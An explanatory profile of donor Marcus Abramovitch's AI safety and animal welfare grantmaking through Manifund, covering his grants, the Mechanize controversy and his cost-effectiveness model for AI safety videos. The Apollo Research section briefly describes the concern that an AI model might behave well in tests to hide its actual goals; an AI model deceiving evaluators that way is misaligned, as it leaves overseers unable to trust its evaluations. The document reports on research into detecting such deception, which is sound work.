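# Marcus Abramovitch on evaluating and funding AI safety charities

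## Who is Marcus Abramovitch, and how did he come to fund AI safety?

Marcus Abramovitch is a trader and donor who since 2023 has directed other people's money to AI safety projects through Manifund, a charitable funding platform. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, in the worst case to humanity as a whole. He has never made it the main cause for his own donations, most of which go to helping animals. He has made his living from poker, cryptocurrency trading and, more recently, a job at an AI company that many people in AI safety object to.

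Abramovitch belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Some members give to global health or to help farmed animals. Others try to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and those who put the most weight on the far future call themselves longtermists. Abramovitch practices what the movement calls earning to give, which means taking well-paid work in order to donate much of the income.

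A few institutions supply much of the money for AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs periodic grant rounds, mostly with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations from many people, and its managers score applications and fund those with a high enough average score. All three mostly wait for people to apply, as Manifund pointed out in 2025 when explaining what it was trying to do differently.

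### How regranting works

Manifund's alternative is regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to an individual, the regrantor, who grants it at their own discretion. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pioneered the model in 2022 and gave out roughly $100 million that way in six months, before the exchange collapsed. Manifund started in 2023 with about $2 million, $1.5 million of it from one anonymous donor, and split the first round among 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Part of the motive was that longtermist donors had nowhere to look for advice, since AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell, which researches and recommends global health charities.

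A donor pays into Manifold for Charity, the registered US nonprofit behind Manifund, and divides the sum among regrantors they trust. A regrantor usually starts by talking to a possible recipient, though people who need money can also post a project on the site for regrantors to find. The regrantor chooses a project and an amount, then writes up their reasons. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in keeping with the charity's mission, but no committee votes on whether the project is any good. If the grant passes, Manifund credits the recipient's account and the recipient withdraws the money. In 2023 Manifund expected this to take less than two weeks from the first conversation, and by 2025 it could get money into a bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation.

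Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the size of the grant and the write-up, so outsiders can follow Abramovitch's thinking on each grant. It sends people with sensitive projects to other funders.

It is unclear whether one part-timer can judge grants better than a professional team. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that, because of diminishing returns, a newcomer with good contacts will spend their first $100,000 better than a full-time grantmaker spends their last. That seems plausible so long as the newcomer knows people whom the professionals don't. Ozzie Gooen, who had experience of the LTFF, was less sure when the programme launched. He thought he made better grants in a team, liked the LTFF's averaging of votes, and worried that regrantors might not spend their full budgets. Austin Chen, who co-founded the prediction market Manifold and leads Manifund,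 replied that teamwork takes time and that he would rather move fast on grants under about $20,000, but conceded that the first regrantors were spending more slowly than he had expected. They have since caught up somewhat. By mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, or about $15,400 each on average.

Another commenter on the launch asked, more rudely, whether Manifund simply gave budgets to people it knew and liked. Chen and his wife, who worked on the site, each had $50,000 to grant. Chen said that they needed to use their own product to improve it, and invited critics to judge the grants themselves. The question has some bearing on Abramovitch too, since he was already prominent on Manifold, where people bet on future events.

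### From poker to a hedge fund

Abramovitch was a chemistry PhD student and a professional poker player before he moved into cryptocurrency. On his Manifund profile, he still describes himself as a managing partner at AltX, which he calls an EA-aligned crypto trading hedge fund, and as a top Manifold trader in his spare time. In a conflict-of-interest disclosure for one of his 2023 grants, he said he might hire one of the researchers as a consultant for his business. He has since left AltX, and in 2026 Manifund listed him as a former hedge fund manager who works as a statistician at Mechanize, an AI company founded in 2025.

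The profile also gives some idea of why Abramovitch, a trader who cares about shrimp, would want to fund AI safety. He thinks AI currently poses the greatest existential risk, though he worries more than most EAs about engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He also fears what he calls value lock-in, a future in which humanity's present treatment of animals becomes permanent. For someone with that fear, how the transition to powerful AI goes matters for animals as well as people.

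### What he gave in 2023

In 2023, his first year as a regrantor, Abramovitch also published a list of his personal donations. They came to $29,003.98.

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Charity Entrepreneurship | $8,003.98 | Helps founders start new charities |
| Insect Institute | $5,000 | Lobbies against the growth of insect farming |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | $5,000 | Better water and less painful slaughter for farmed shrimp |
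| Rethink Priorities | $5,000 | Research to guide EA giving |
| Animal Ethics | $5,000 | Advocacy and research on animals, including their long-term future |
| Wild Animal Initiative | $1,000 | Wild animal welfare |

He gave his official income for the year as $45,000, so the donations total 64% of it. He said this overstates the sacrifice a little. About $11,000 came from mana, Manifold's play currency, which traders could turn into charitable donations, and the rest amounts to 40% of his salary. He also had savings and some investment income that he found hard to quantify. The largest of the six gifts was the least deliberate. He had money in a Canadian charitable account, a change in tax law had left him few places to send it, and someone helped him find a way to give it to Charity Entrepreneurship.

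His reasoning about shrimp is typical of him. Other Manifold users had made fun of that donation, so he explained it to them as a bet. He wrote that the world behaves as though a market on whether shrimp are sentient stood at 0%, while he would put the chance at 30–40%. Farmers raise around 440 billion shrimp a year, more than five times the number of all farmed land animals. Nobody will sell him shares at 0%, but donating lets him make a similar bet. The argument for insects is the same, with a lower probability and even larger numbers. The bet also depends on how much a shrimp's suffering matters compared with a person's, and a critic could accept every figure and still doubt that a probability of sentience tells us that.

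He also considered the standard advice that a small donor should find the single best charity and give it everything. He thought the argument was good but did not follow it, mostly because he expected to have far more to give within a few years and wanted to get to know several organisations before then.

None of the $29,003.98 went to AI safety. Abramovitch thought animal welfare was more neglected, and that a dollar spent there prevented orders of magnitude more suffering than one spent on global health. When a reader asked about existential risk, he answered that the field already had more money than it could use. He also had a separate budget for existential risk, $100,000 of other people's money that he received in two deposits during 2023, and he treated it as reserved for that purpose. Early on he recommended a pilot of electrical stunners for shrimp, which Manifund publicised as one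 of the most exciting unfunded opportunities in animal welfare, but he granted it only one dollar. He explained in the write-up that the donor had meant the money for longtermist purposes and that it would be wrong to spend it on anything else, but that a dollar would get the project onto the site, where others could see it. He was stricter than Manifund, whose rules let regrantors choose projects in any cause area.

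He has since given much more. *Manifund's Falcon Fund* (2026), an announcement under Abramovitch's and Chen's names, reports that he has donated about $1.5 million over his lifetime, mostly for animals, and that this is more than 60% of everything he has earned. If both numbers are right, he has earned less than $2.5 million. These are Manifund's figures, published in an appeal for a new animal welfare fund that he leads, so they are part of a sales pitch. Abramovitch added in the comments that he had given about $450,000 to animal welfare in the previous five months, and would have given less without his investment in Mechanize.

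### Mechanize

Mechanize's launch announcement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, lists Abramovitch as an investor alongside Patrick Collison of Stripe and Jeff Dean of Google. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched the company in April 2025. All three had worked as researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Fudzilla's *Mechanize thinks you're surplus to economic requirements* (2025) quoted Besiroglu calling for "full automation of all work". The company builds simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning: an AI agent attempts a task, such as a piece of programming, and receives a score, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The founders put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the world's total wages.

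People who fear advanced AI mostly want more time to learn how to control it, and Mechanize aims to make it arrive sooner. Its founders came from Epoch, which made matters worse for people who had thought Epoch was on the side of safety, though others doubted that it ever was. When Mechanize turned to automating software engineering first, Chris Leong called the company "even more irresponsible" than he had thought. The worry is that AI that can write software can also help build better AI faster. Barnett replied that he thinks such a runaway process is unlikely, and that he would favour acceleration even if he expected one, because it brings medical and economic benefits to people alive today without predictably causing long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. Mowshowitz thinks these beliefs are wrong, but granted that anyone who held them would naturally start a company like Mechanize.

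Abramovitch's role in the founding of Mechanize became an issue in April 2026 because the fund announcement credited him with having "nudged" his friend Erdil to start the company and with offering its first investment. Manifund had listed this under his AI safety record. Michael Dickens objected that it hardly belonged there, since Mechanize wants to replace human labour and denies that misaligned AI is a concern. Abramovitch then disowned the story, saying that Erdil was starting the company anyway and that Chen had wanted the anecdote included. Chen took responsibility for any error and, after talking to Abramovitch, made a smaller claim: his main influence had been to persuade the three founders that a nonprofit was the wrong structure for what they wanted to do.

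Abramovitch argued that his investment had changed nothing, because Mechanize had no trouble raising money and his cheque replaced part of another investor's. If so, the main effect was to move some of the profit from that investor to him, and from him to animal charities. In the LessWrong discussion of *Manifund's Falcon Fund* he added that all of Mechanize's revenue comes from selling environments to AI labs, so anyone comfortable investing in the labs should be comfortable investing in Mechanize. That argument only works on people who already accept investing in the labs, which is the harder of the two to accept. His critic there wasn't comfortable with either, and had turned down chances to invest in labs.

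Chen defended the company more broadly. He thinks most for-profit businesses do good, likes it when people who share his values get rich and give the money away, and leans in favour of faster progress at Anthropic, which he took to be Mechanize's main customer. He isn't a detached observer, since Manifund had given Besiroglu one of its AI safety regranting budgets in 2025.

Working at Mechanize is harder to excuse than holding shares in it. The point about the replaced cheque doesn't fully apply to a job, because a company presumably gets better work from the statistician it wanted than from the next candidate. Abramovitch's answer is that the work is good in itself. In a comment mostly about why AI safety people should not decide how animal welfare money is spent, he wrote that what he does at Mechanize is "very important for (classical) AI safety", by which he seems to mean protecting humans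 from AI, as distinct from his fund's work on AI and animals. He didn't say how, and he has also written that he can't say much about the job. Barnett and Chen don't explain it either when they defend the company. Barnett thinks the danger is small and Chen thinks the business is good for the world, but both could be right without Mechanize making AI any safer.

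## Which projects has he funded, and for what reasons?

Abramovitch uses his Manifund profile to tell donors what to expect from him. He thinks EA is too cautious, because people exaggerate the ways a project could do harm, and he wants it to be more ambitious and entrepreneurial. He likes people to start on the core problem early, since they learn things by working on it that they wouldn't learn by thinking about it. So he would rather pay for research on detecting deception in AI systems than help someone train for a career in AI safety, or set up an organisation that teaches researchers how to reason. He is also wary of bad incentives, but he cares most about the people. He thinks a very smart person who shares his values is a better bet than a good idea, and he considers himself "a very good judge of people". If he knows someone like that, he is willing to fund them without knowing enough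 to assess their research.

Abramovitch spent nearly all of his $100,000 from 2023 on eight projects. The recipients have had three years to show results, so there is now some evidence on how well his approach works.

### Bets on people

His largest grant, $25,000 in July 2023, went to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. Bloom helped maintain TransformerLens, a popular software package for this work, and Anthropic had cited him in a research update. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had ranked Bloom first among a batch of applicants. Abramovitch's one worry was that Bloom might learn more on a team with mentors.

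Bloom began by studying how small models that navigate a grid represent goals. In early 2024 he reported that this had gone more slowly than he expected and that he couldn't claim to have advanced the field much. He asked Abramovitch and another donor, who had also given $25,000, whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, a new technique for breaking a network's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise. They agreed, and Bloom went on to release SAE Lens, a software library for the technique. According to Manifund (2026), he is now model transparency lead at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Abramovitch rated the grant 10/10. That seems a fair judgment of Bloom, though the research he originally proposed mostly didn't work out.

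Lisa Thiergart received $15,000 for a project with David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. They wanted to scan volunteers' brains and look for a simple mapping from brain activity to a language model's internal activity. Thiergart had already worked on activation steering, in which researchers add a set of numbers to a model's internal activity to change what it writes. With a good enough mapping, they might steer a model towards the mental states of particular people, or train it to make value judgements more like humans do. Abramovitch interviewed Thiergart and was impressed by how clearly she explained the idea. He also thought AI safety was short of managers and that she could become one. He said he lacked the background to judge whether the experiment was worth doing, and called the grant "far more of a bet on the people than on the project".

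The full experiment had a budget of $244,000. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, matched Abramovitch's $15,000, and almost nobody else gave anything. When Abramovitch asked for an update in early 2024, the work had not started and the money was still in Thiergart's account. She planned to decide by the end of March whether to raise more, find something cheaper or return the funds. Manifund's project page, *Activation vector steering with BCI*, records no start, result or refund after that. Abramovitch remained "bullish" on Thiergart, and Manifund made her a regrantor in 2025.

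Manifund (2025) advises its regrantors to "fund people, not projects", a rule from startup investing that Abramovitch also follows. The advice suits a grant like Bloom's, which paid for his time, because a capable person who finds that a plan isn't working can use the time for something better. It suits Thiergart's project less well, because her plan needed a scanner, volunteers and ethical approval, and she had about an eighth of the money. Abramovitch didn't need to understand the neuroscience to see that risk, and he acknowledged it when he wrote that the project was expensive and that he was counting on others to contribute.

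The table lists four of his other grants from that year.

| Project | Amount | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on how to present EA and longtermism | $16,650 | Someone he trusted recommended it, and he could hardly believe nobody had done it |
| Forecasts of the effects of AI policies | $9,000 | It was cheap, and policymakers might use the results |
| Interpretability research by Kunvar, an independent researcher | $8,500 | He knew Kunvar to be very smart |
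| Alignment research by Lawrence Chan | $4,800 | Nanda and another researcher endorsed it |

The experiments on presentation are hard to reconcile with his preference for direct work, and he didn't know the people running them. The odd amount is what he had left in his account.

Abramovitch often judged people by which experts vouched for them. Nanda vouched for Bloom and Chan, and outside reviewers had given Thiergart good feedback. This is a sensible method for someone without a technical background, but it means the later success of his grantees isn't very strong evidence of his own ability to spot talent. Kunvar would be a better test, because Abramovitch had talked with him many times and doubted that other funders would notice how able he was. He hasn't reported on Manifund how that grant turned out.

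By contrast, *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes another regrantor's plan not to get too excited about grants that required a close look at the project first. Under that plan, Thiergart's experiment would probably have gone to a funder who knew some neuroscience.

### Timaeus and the $160 million grant

Abramovitch similarly admitted that he was "not equipped to judge" the theory behind Timaeus, a research group that began in August 2023 as a six-month project called "Scoping Developmental Interpretability". Its founders wanted to know how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They suspected that much of it appears in phase transitions, sudden shifts a little like water freezing, and they hoped to detect these with singular learning theory, a mathematical approach. Abramovitch, who had studied chemistry, liked the idea that knowledge from physics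 and chemistry might carry over. He also thought that the researchers were cheap for their quality, that Jesse Hoogland explained the ideas well, and that the project would bring a talented mathematician, Daniel Murfet, into the field. He gave $10,000 because he wanted to help the project pass a $125,000 threshold and still have some money for two more grants.

Manifund now treats this as its greatest success. In June 2026 Timaeus joined with researchers from the UK AISI's alignment team to form Resolution, a large nonprofit, and a month later Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to it. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the commitment "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

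Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates what the early funding would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the Resolution grant, or $32 million, a return of about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. Four regrantors gave about $143,000 of that 2023 funding, and their stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had cost up to then. By the same calculation, Abramovitch's $10,000 would have become roughly $530,000.

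This is an odd way to measure charity, because a startup's valuation estimates what its owners could get back, whereas a grant is money for the charity to spend. Resolution has hardly begun to show what it can do with the money. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. Counting only the guaranteed $108 million lowers the return to about 36 times. The 20% is a guess, and Manifund chose this grant in hindsight from hundreds while raising money for more regranting.

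The founders had already applied to SFF when they posted their project on Manifund, and SFF gave them around $500,000 later that year. Richardson (2025), a member of Manifund's staff, thought in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that they would probably have received the later funding even without Manifund. Hoogland says that Manifund's money let them start months earlier, and is fairly sure that having well-known public backers helped with SFF. Those months matter if AI is moving as fast as these people think. Still, Abramovitch supplied only 7% of the money behind the earlier start. Hubinger was the main funder and had mentored Hoogland, so he deserves most of the credit for spotting the group.

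Richardson thinks the research since 2023 has shown Timaeus' approach to be worth pursuing, but calls his own understanding of it shallow. Timaeus has published numerous papers, but it has also dropped some planned work. Its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, which covers a later Manifund project, reports that the group received $80,680 of the $670,000 it wanted, never built a planned detector for hidden backdoors in models, and skipped a study of jailbreaking. Abramovitch did not fund that project. He took Timaeus off his list once SFF funded it, as a donor who cares about counterfactual impact should.

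### Apollo Research

Abramovitch's fullest assessment of any organisation is a comment on Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a 2023 request for about $600,000. Apollo had launched in London that May to test AI systems for deception. It was particularly concerned that a model might behave well in tests to hide its actual goals.

He gave seven reasons for thinking Apollo would be "very hard to beat". Several of its staff could have worked at top AI labs, they took the alignment problem seriously, and Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, passed Abramovitch's own test of talent and character. Abramovitch thought deception was the most important problem and that Apollo could make progress on it. He also thought Apollo might become a centre for AI safety in Europe. Within four years, it might learn to spend more than $20 million a year effectively,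 which appealed to him because he thought EA struggled to find productive uses for large sums. Finally, he hoped Apollo would become a nonprofit rather than a company selling audits, and thought donations in its first few years would decide which.

His reservations were mostly about money. He was concerned that Apollo cost a lot per person, even though Hobbhahn had told him that the staff were already taking large pay cuts. Apollo replied that its estimate of $200,000 a year per person included computing, pensions, visas and office space, which independent researchers usually leave out of their applications. Abramovitch also couldn't see why SFF and Open Philanthropy didn't pay for everything. He guessed that they were afraid of seeding another group that would end up speeding up AI, or that they wanted other donors to pay. Apollo said that it trained no models of its own and would find it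 difficult to change direction. He also worried that nobody was deciding how much money Apollo should have. He expected it to raise as much as it could, which takes up staff time and may not be best for the movement as a whole. Apollo said its target was "not infinite", but that it could use more money immediately.

In the same comment, he advised funders to be wary of independent researchers, "with rare exceptions", until groups like Apollo had all the money they needed. Yet he gave a total of $38,300 to three researchers working independently, Bloom, Kunvar and Chan, and $9,999 to Apollo.

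He ended by predicting that a review 18 months to two years later would find that Apollo had achieved more per dollar than most grants. He conceded that this would be very hard to measure, and neither he nor Manifund has published such a comparison. Apollo has done well in absolute terms. By the end of that period, in 2025, its tests had appeared in the safety reports for OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to the list in Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Apollo has since grown to about forty people, and in November 2026 it published the results of a pilot in which six of its evaluators spent four months examining OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models.

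It is much less clear that Abramovitch's money made a difference. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 that June, and SFF had added about $500,000. Hubinger and Tristan Hume, another regrantor, planned to give $300,000 together. Manifund is less excited about this grant than about its other successes, for the same reason.

Abramovitch had hoped for a nonprofit, but in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and had raised money from investors. It argued that it couldn't meet the demand for its work as a nonprofit, and it set aside board seats for independent directors who may put the mission first. It now sells software for monitoring AI coding agents. This shouldn't have surprised Abramovitch, because Apollo had announced the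 plan in the application he was commenting on.

### The second budget

By May 2025 Abramovitch had another $100,000 to grant. He spent much less of it on technical research.

The main exception was a $24,110 grant in December 2025 to Krishna Patel. She was trying to confine a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to one part of the model, so that developers could switch that part off and leave the rest working. After a call of about 45 minutes, Abramovitch gave the project his entire remaining balance. He was impressed by how clearly Patel explained her aim and how she would measure success, and he accepted her reasons for working outside a major lab. He had no major reservations and expected the grant to resemble Bloom's. The project reached its $150,000 goal, mostly through a single donation of $120,890 from someone else.

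Most of the other grants went to public communication or to work on harms that AI already causes. In May 2025 he gave $5,000 to *Making God*, a documentary on the risks of AI. He thought communication with the public was the most valuable neglected work in the field, and hoped the film would get people talking about the subject over dinner. He gave $7,500 to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI, although he worried that it was growing too fast and hadn't been very cost-effective. He admitted he hadn't done many calculations to support this. He turned down an AI safety TikTok channel because of its cost, and gave $5,000 to a project to measure the value of such content.

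He gave $10,000 to research on how scammers use AI against elderly people. He was most interested in the next step, a model that could detect scam emails, because the researcher could then test whether people clicked on fewer of them. Researchers working on much more advanced AI rarely get such quick feedback.

Abramovitch's most awkward grant is the $20,000 he gave to CaML, a group that tries to make AI systems value animals and other nonhuman minds, because he sits on its board and helped write the grant proposal. He disclosed both facts. He made the grant because he finds it hard to imagine a good future in which AI doesn't value all sentient life. Ryan Kidd, another regrantor, added $10,000. Richardson had already criticised a similar grant, Dan Hendrycks's $250,000 to a project of his own organisation. Richardson argued that donors who like a regrantor's own projects can give to them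 directly, while the point of regranting is to use the regrantor's ability to find other people's projects. The argument also applies to a board member, though less strongly, and Abramovitch's own profile says he is wary of misaligned incentives.

Two grants had little to do with AI safety. He gave $7,500 for videos on free speech in the UK, where he said police arrest around 10,000 people a year for non-violent speech. He justified this on longtermist grounds, arguing that humanity needs open debate to work out good values. He also gave $20,000 for a YouTube channel on progress studies, which looks at what drives scientific and economic progress. Its creator, Justin, had been writing scripts for a fast-growing AI safety channel, and Abramovitch's first reservation was that the grant would take him away from it. He went ahead because he thinks people should generally work on what they want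 to. The two grants used more than a quarter of the budget. In 2023 he had held back from spending longtermist money to help shrimp, so he seems to have become somewhat less strict about what he funds, or perhaps his new donors set fewer conditions.

### The Falcon Fund

The CaML grant combined Abramovitch's two main interests, animal welfare and AI, and since spring 2026 he has had his own fund for such grants. The Falcon Fund, which Manifund hosts, makes grants for animal welfare, especially where it overlaps with advanced AI. It aimed to raise $2 million by mid-May and to make each grant, of $25,000 to $150,000, in under a week. Abramovitch takes no salary, and Manifund keeps 5% for its costs.

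Manifund justifies the fund by arguing that people who fund AI safety mostly ignore what happens to animals, while people who fund animal welfare mostly assume that the world in ten years will look like today's. If advanced AI is coming soon, a campaign that works slowly may come too late, and the values that developers build into AI systems could affect animals for a very long time. The fund wants to pay for tests of how AI models treat animals, in the hope that labs will compete to score well, and for ready-made passages on animal welfare that labs could add to the documents they use to shape a model's character. It also wants a watchdog to track how factory farms use AI.

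The argument is most convincing to donors who expect both rapid progress and some lasting effect from what developers do now. A donor who doubts either has good reason to prefer improving conditions on farms, where the benefit to animals comes sooner and is easier to check. The fund is open to such projects if they are unusually strong.

In mid-2026 Abramovitch granted $20,000, a little under the fund's usual minimum, for "mid-training" data on animal welfare. Developers use such data after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and before the final stages that turn it into an assistant. Constance Li, who leads the nonprofit Sentient Futures, was running a short project to pay people to write examples, some of them fictional, in which AI systems treat animals well and explain why. The explanations matter most, because a model that learns the reasons may apply them in situations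 the examples never covered. Abramovitch thought animal advocates would write better explanations than lab employees because they had spent more time on the philosophy, and he knew of no other grantmaker who would fund the project.

He doubted that the data would have a large effect on models at this scale, and warned that later reinforcement learning might remove the new behaviour.

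## How did he measure the value of AI safety videos?

Abramovitch thinks AI safety donors calculate too little, though he made most of these grants by judging people and rarely tried to work out what each dollar achieved. In September 2025 he and Austin Chen published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which he called a first attempt at a "GiveWell for AI safety". GiveWell estimates how much good a dollar does in global health and publishes its spreadsheets so that readers can change the assumptions. Abramovitch wanted common units for AI safety too, so that donors could see where their money did more.

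A week earlier, Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, had asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) whether AI safety had an equivalent of GiveWell. Michael Dickens answered that it didn't. He thought nobody could estimate a charity's effect on extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour, and that rough estimates would depend on made-up numbers, though he still wanted people to make more of them. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell, added that AI safety changes so fast that estimates soon go out of date. *GiveWell for AI safety: lessons learned in a week* describes an earlier attempt for Manifund, which took about 20 hours and didn't produce a cost-effectiveness model.

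Abramovitch started with communication because anyone can see what it produces, which isn't true of much policy work, and because it is easier to assess than technical research. He chose YouTube because it had the most accessible numbers.

### Counting minutes and money

The basic unit is the viewer-minute (VM), one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel. He multiplied views by length, then by 33%, the average share of a video he assumed people watch, based on conversations with creators. Where creators sent him their own figures, he used those instead.

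He counted people's time as a cost even when it was unpaid, and asked unpaid creators what they could earn elsewhere. Drew Spartz had spent $100,000 and about a year of his time on his channel, AI Species, so Abramovitch put the total at $200,000. This is sensible, since a channel shouldn't look more efficient just because its owner isn't yet drawing a salary.

He subtracted a channel's advertising and sponsorship income from its costs, which causes problems when the two are nearly equal. The Cognitive Revolution podcast had spent about $500,000 over two years, half of it on pay for its host, Nathan Labenz, and had earned about the same amount. That would make its net cost zero and its result per dollar infinite. Abramovitch instead valued Labenz's time at $250,000 a year, which gave a net cost of $250,000. He admitted that this case "somewhat breaks" his formula. The podcast ranked near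 the top, but its exact position depends on the value he assigned to Labenz's time.

He then adjusted the minutes for quality:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

QAVM stands for quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, and the last three factors are his own scores.

| Factor | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qa, quality of audience | How much it matters to reach these viewers | 1 for a random person anywhere in the world; usually 0.1 to 100 |
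| Qf, fidelity of message | How well the video conveys its message, and how important the message is | 1 for an average video by Robert Miles; usually 0.01 to 10 |
| Qm, alignment of message | How close the message is to the one the donor most wants viewers to hear | −1 to 1 |

An audience of only the US president might have a Qa of a billion. A donor who would trade three minutes of some video for one minute of a Miles video should give the first video a Qf of one third. A donor who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and cares half as much about a call to pause AI, would give the jobs message a Qm of 1 and the pause message 0.5. A video urging faster AI development might get −1. The importance of the message seems to be counted twice, in both Qf and Qm.

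Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce 150–300 QAVM per dollar, or two and a half to five hours of attention. They compared this with three ways of buying attention directly. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would yield 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting existing videos on YouTube would yield about 8. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement cost $8 million and reached 120 million people, which also comes to about 8, or 24 if each American viewer is counted as three.

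The comparison is a little unfair, because the channels' figures include quality scores and most of the others don't. Without the scores, Miles's channel gets about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar, four times as many as YouTube promotion. But the advertising figures leave out the cost of making the content. Chen thought setting Qa at 1 for a random human might inflate all the scores, since people who watch YouTube are better off than the world average. He was more confident in the ranking than in what one QAVM is worth.

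### The case of Robert Miles

Miles has made videos about AI safety for around ten years. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of them. He put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year, which gives 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. He gave Miles a total quality score of 12, and multiplying by that score gives about 379 QAVM per dollar.

Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in total. His channel had 46.4 million minutes of watch time, according to YouTube's data, and the study had left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. He estimated the total with these included at 144 million minutes, or 121 million without his earliest videos, which no donor had funded. The table applies the quality score of 12 to each combination.

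| Minutes watched | QAVM per dollar at $1 million | QAVM per dollar at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (original estimate) | 379 | 1,264 |
| 46.4 million (his own channel) | 557 | 1,856 |
| 121 million (adding later Computerphile videos) | 1,455 | 4,849 |
| 144 million (adding all Computerphile videos) | 1,724 | 5,747 |

With Miles's corrections, he comes out up to 15 times as cost-effective as in the study, which is probably too generous. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include Miles's unpaid time, since the study counted unpaid time for everyone. Counting the Computerphile minutes also ignores what that channel spent on making the videos. But even at $1 million, adding those minutes roughly quadruples the original result, so the study probably underrated the best-known person in its field by a wide margin.

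The score of 12 came out of a disagreement over the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Chen wanted to include Patel, who has a very influential audience, but Abramovitch thought few of Patel's episodes were about AI safety. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and nobody named Patel. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles. Abramovitch took this as evidence that Miles's audience was unusually valuable, and thought 12 might be too low.

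Abramovitch met around 46 of the 50 people he polled at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday. He accepted that this skewed the answers. Trazzi pointed out that for years Miles was almost the only person the phrase "AI safety YouTuber" described, and that valuable people watching Miles doesn't mean most of his viewers are valuable. Abramovitch also argued that the average American already earns about seven times the world average, and that Miles attracts young people who like science and mathematics. This argument supports a high score better than the poll does. The three careers are closer to a real outcome than anything else he collected, but he used them only as a reason to raise Qa.

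Miles also benefits from being the standard for Qf, where everyone else scored 0.5 or less. A reader of Chen and Abramovitch's newsletter version suggested using Anthropic's videos as a more ordinary baseline. This would raise every channel's score without changing their ranking.

### Trazzi's complaints

Trazzi did badly in the study and found several errors in it. The largest was in the figure for his TikTok channel, which Abramovitch had put at 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi had given him views but not watch time, so Abramovitch had estimated the minutes from the average length of a clip. The actual watch time was about 4.15 million minutes, roughly ten times the estimate.

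They also disagreed about the cost. Trazzi counted the $8,000 he had earned in four weeks under a grant. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since the first clip at the same weekly rate, which came to $26,000. He had used the same rule for everyone, and Trazzi let him keep the number. Even at $26,000, the corrected minutes work out to 160 per dollar, about nine times the published figure.

Trazzi said he heard about the study on the day Abramovitch planned to publish it, and offered to help if they would wait. Chen replied that they preferred to publish quickly and correct mistakes in public, since the two of them together were spending about a quarter of one full-time job on it. That is a reasonable way to run a small project, though a creator looking for funding might object to having errors about their work published.

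The entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast was also wrong, or at least badly labelled. Its 17 million views were for the institute's whole channel. About 12 million of them came from three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and only about a million came from the podcast. Abramovitch said he had meant to assess the whole channel, but the $500,000 cost looks more like a budget for the podcast. He conceded that this entry involved the most guesswork. Trazzi also doubted that people watch a third of a long podcast, since viewers of his own most popular ones watch about 12%.

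The argument over quality scores was harder to settle. Abramovitch gave the TikTok channel a total score of 0.1, and Trazzi thought it should be 1. With the corrected minutes, Abramovitch's score gives 16 QAVM per dollar, which is poor, and Trazzi's gives 160, which is in the range for good channels. Most of the gap comes from fidelity, which Abramovitch put at 0.1 because Trazzi was mainly posting clips from other people's podcasts. Trazzi put it at 0.45, answering that most of the watch time came from clips of one to four minutes, which were long enough to make an argument. His initial figure was 0.9, but Neel Nanda couldn't imagine any TikTok content deserving a score that high.

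Trazzi had a better case about his YouTube channel, The Inside View, which got a score of 0.2. Its second most popular video is an interview with Miles, whose own channel scored 60 times higher. Cognitive Revolution, which scored 12 times higher, had republished one of Trazzi's interviews. Nanda agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable. Abramovitch replied that he had watched a lot of AI safety videos to set the scores and that anyone could enter their own, but he didn't explain why the scores differed so much.

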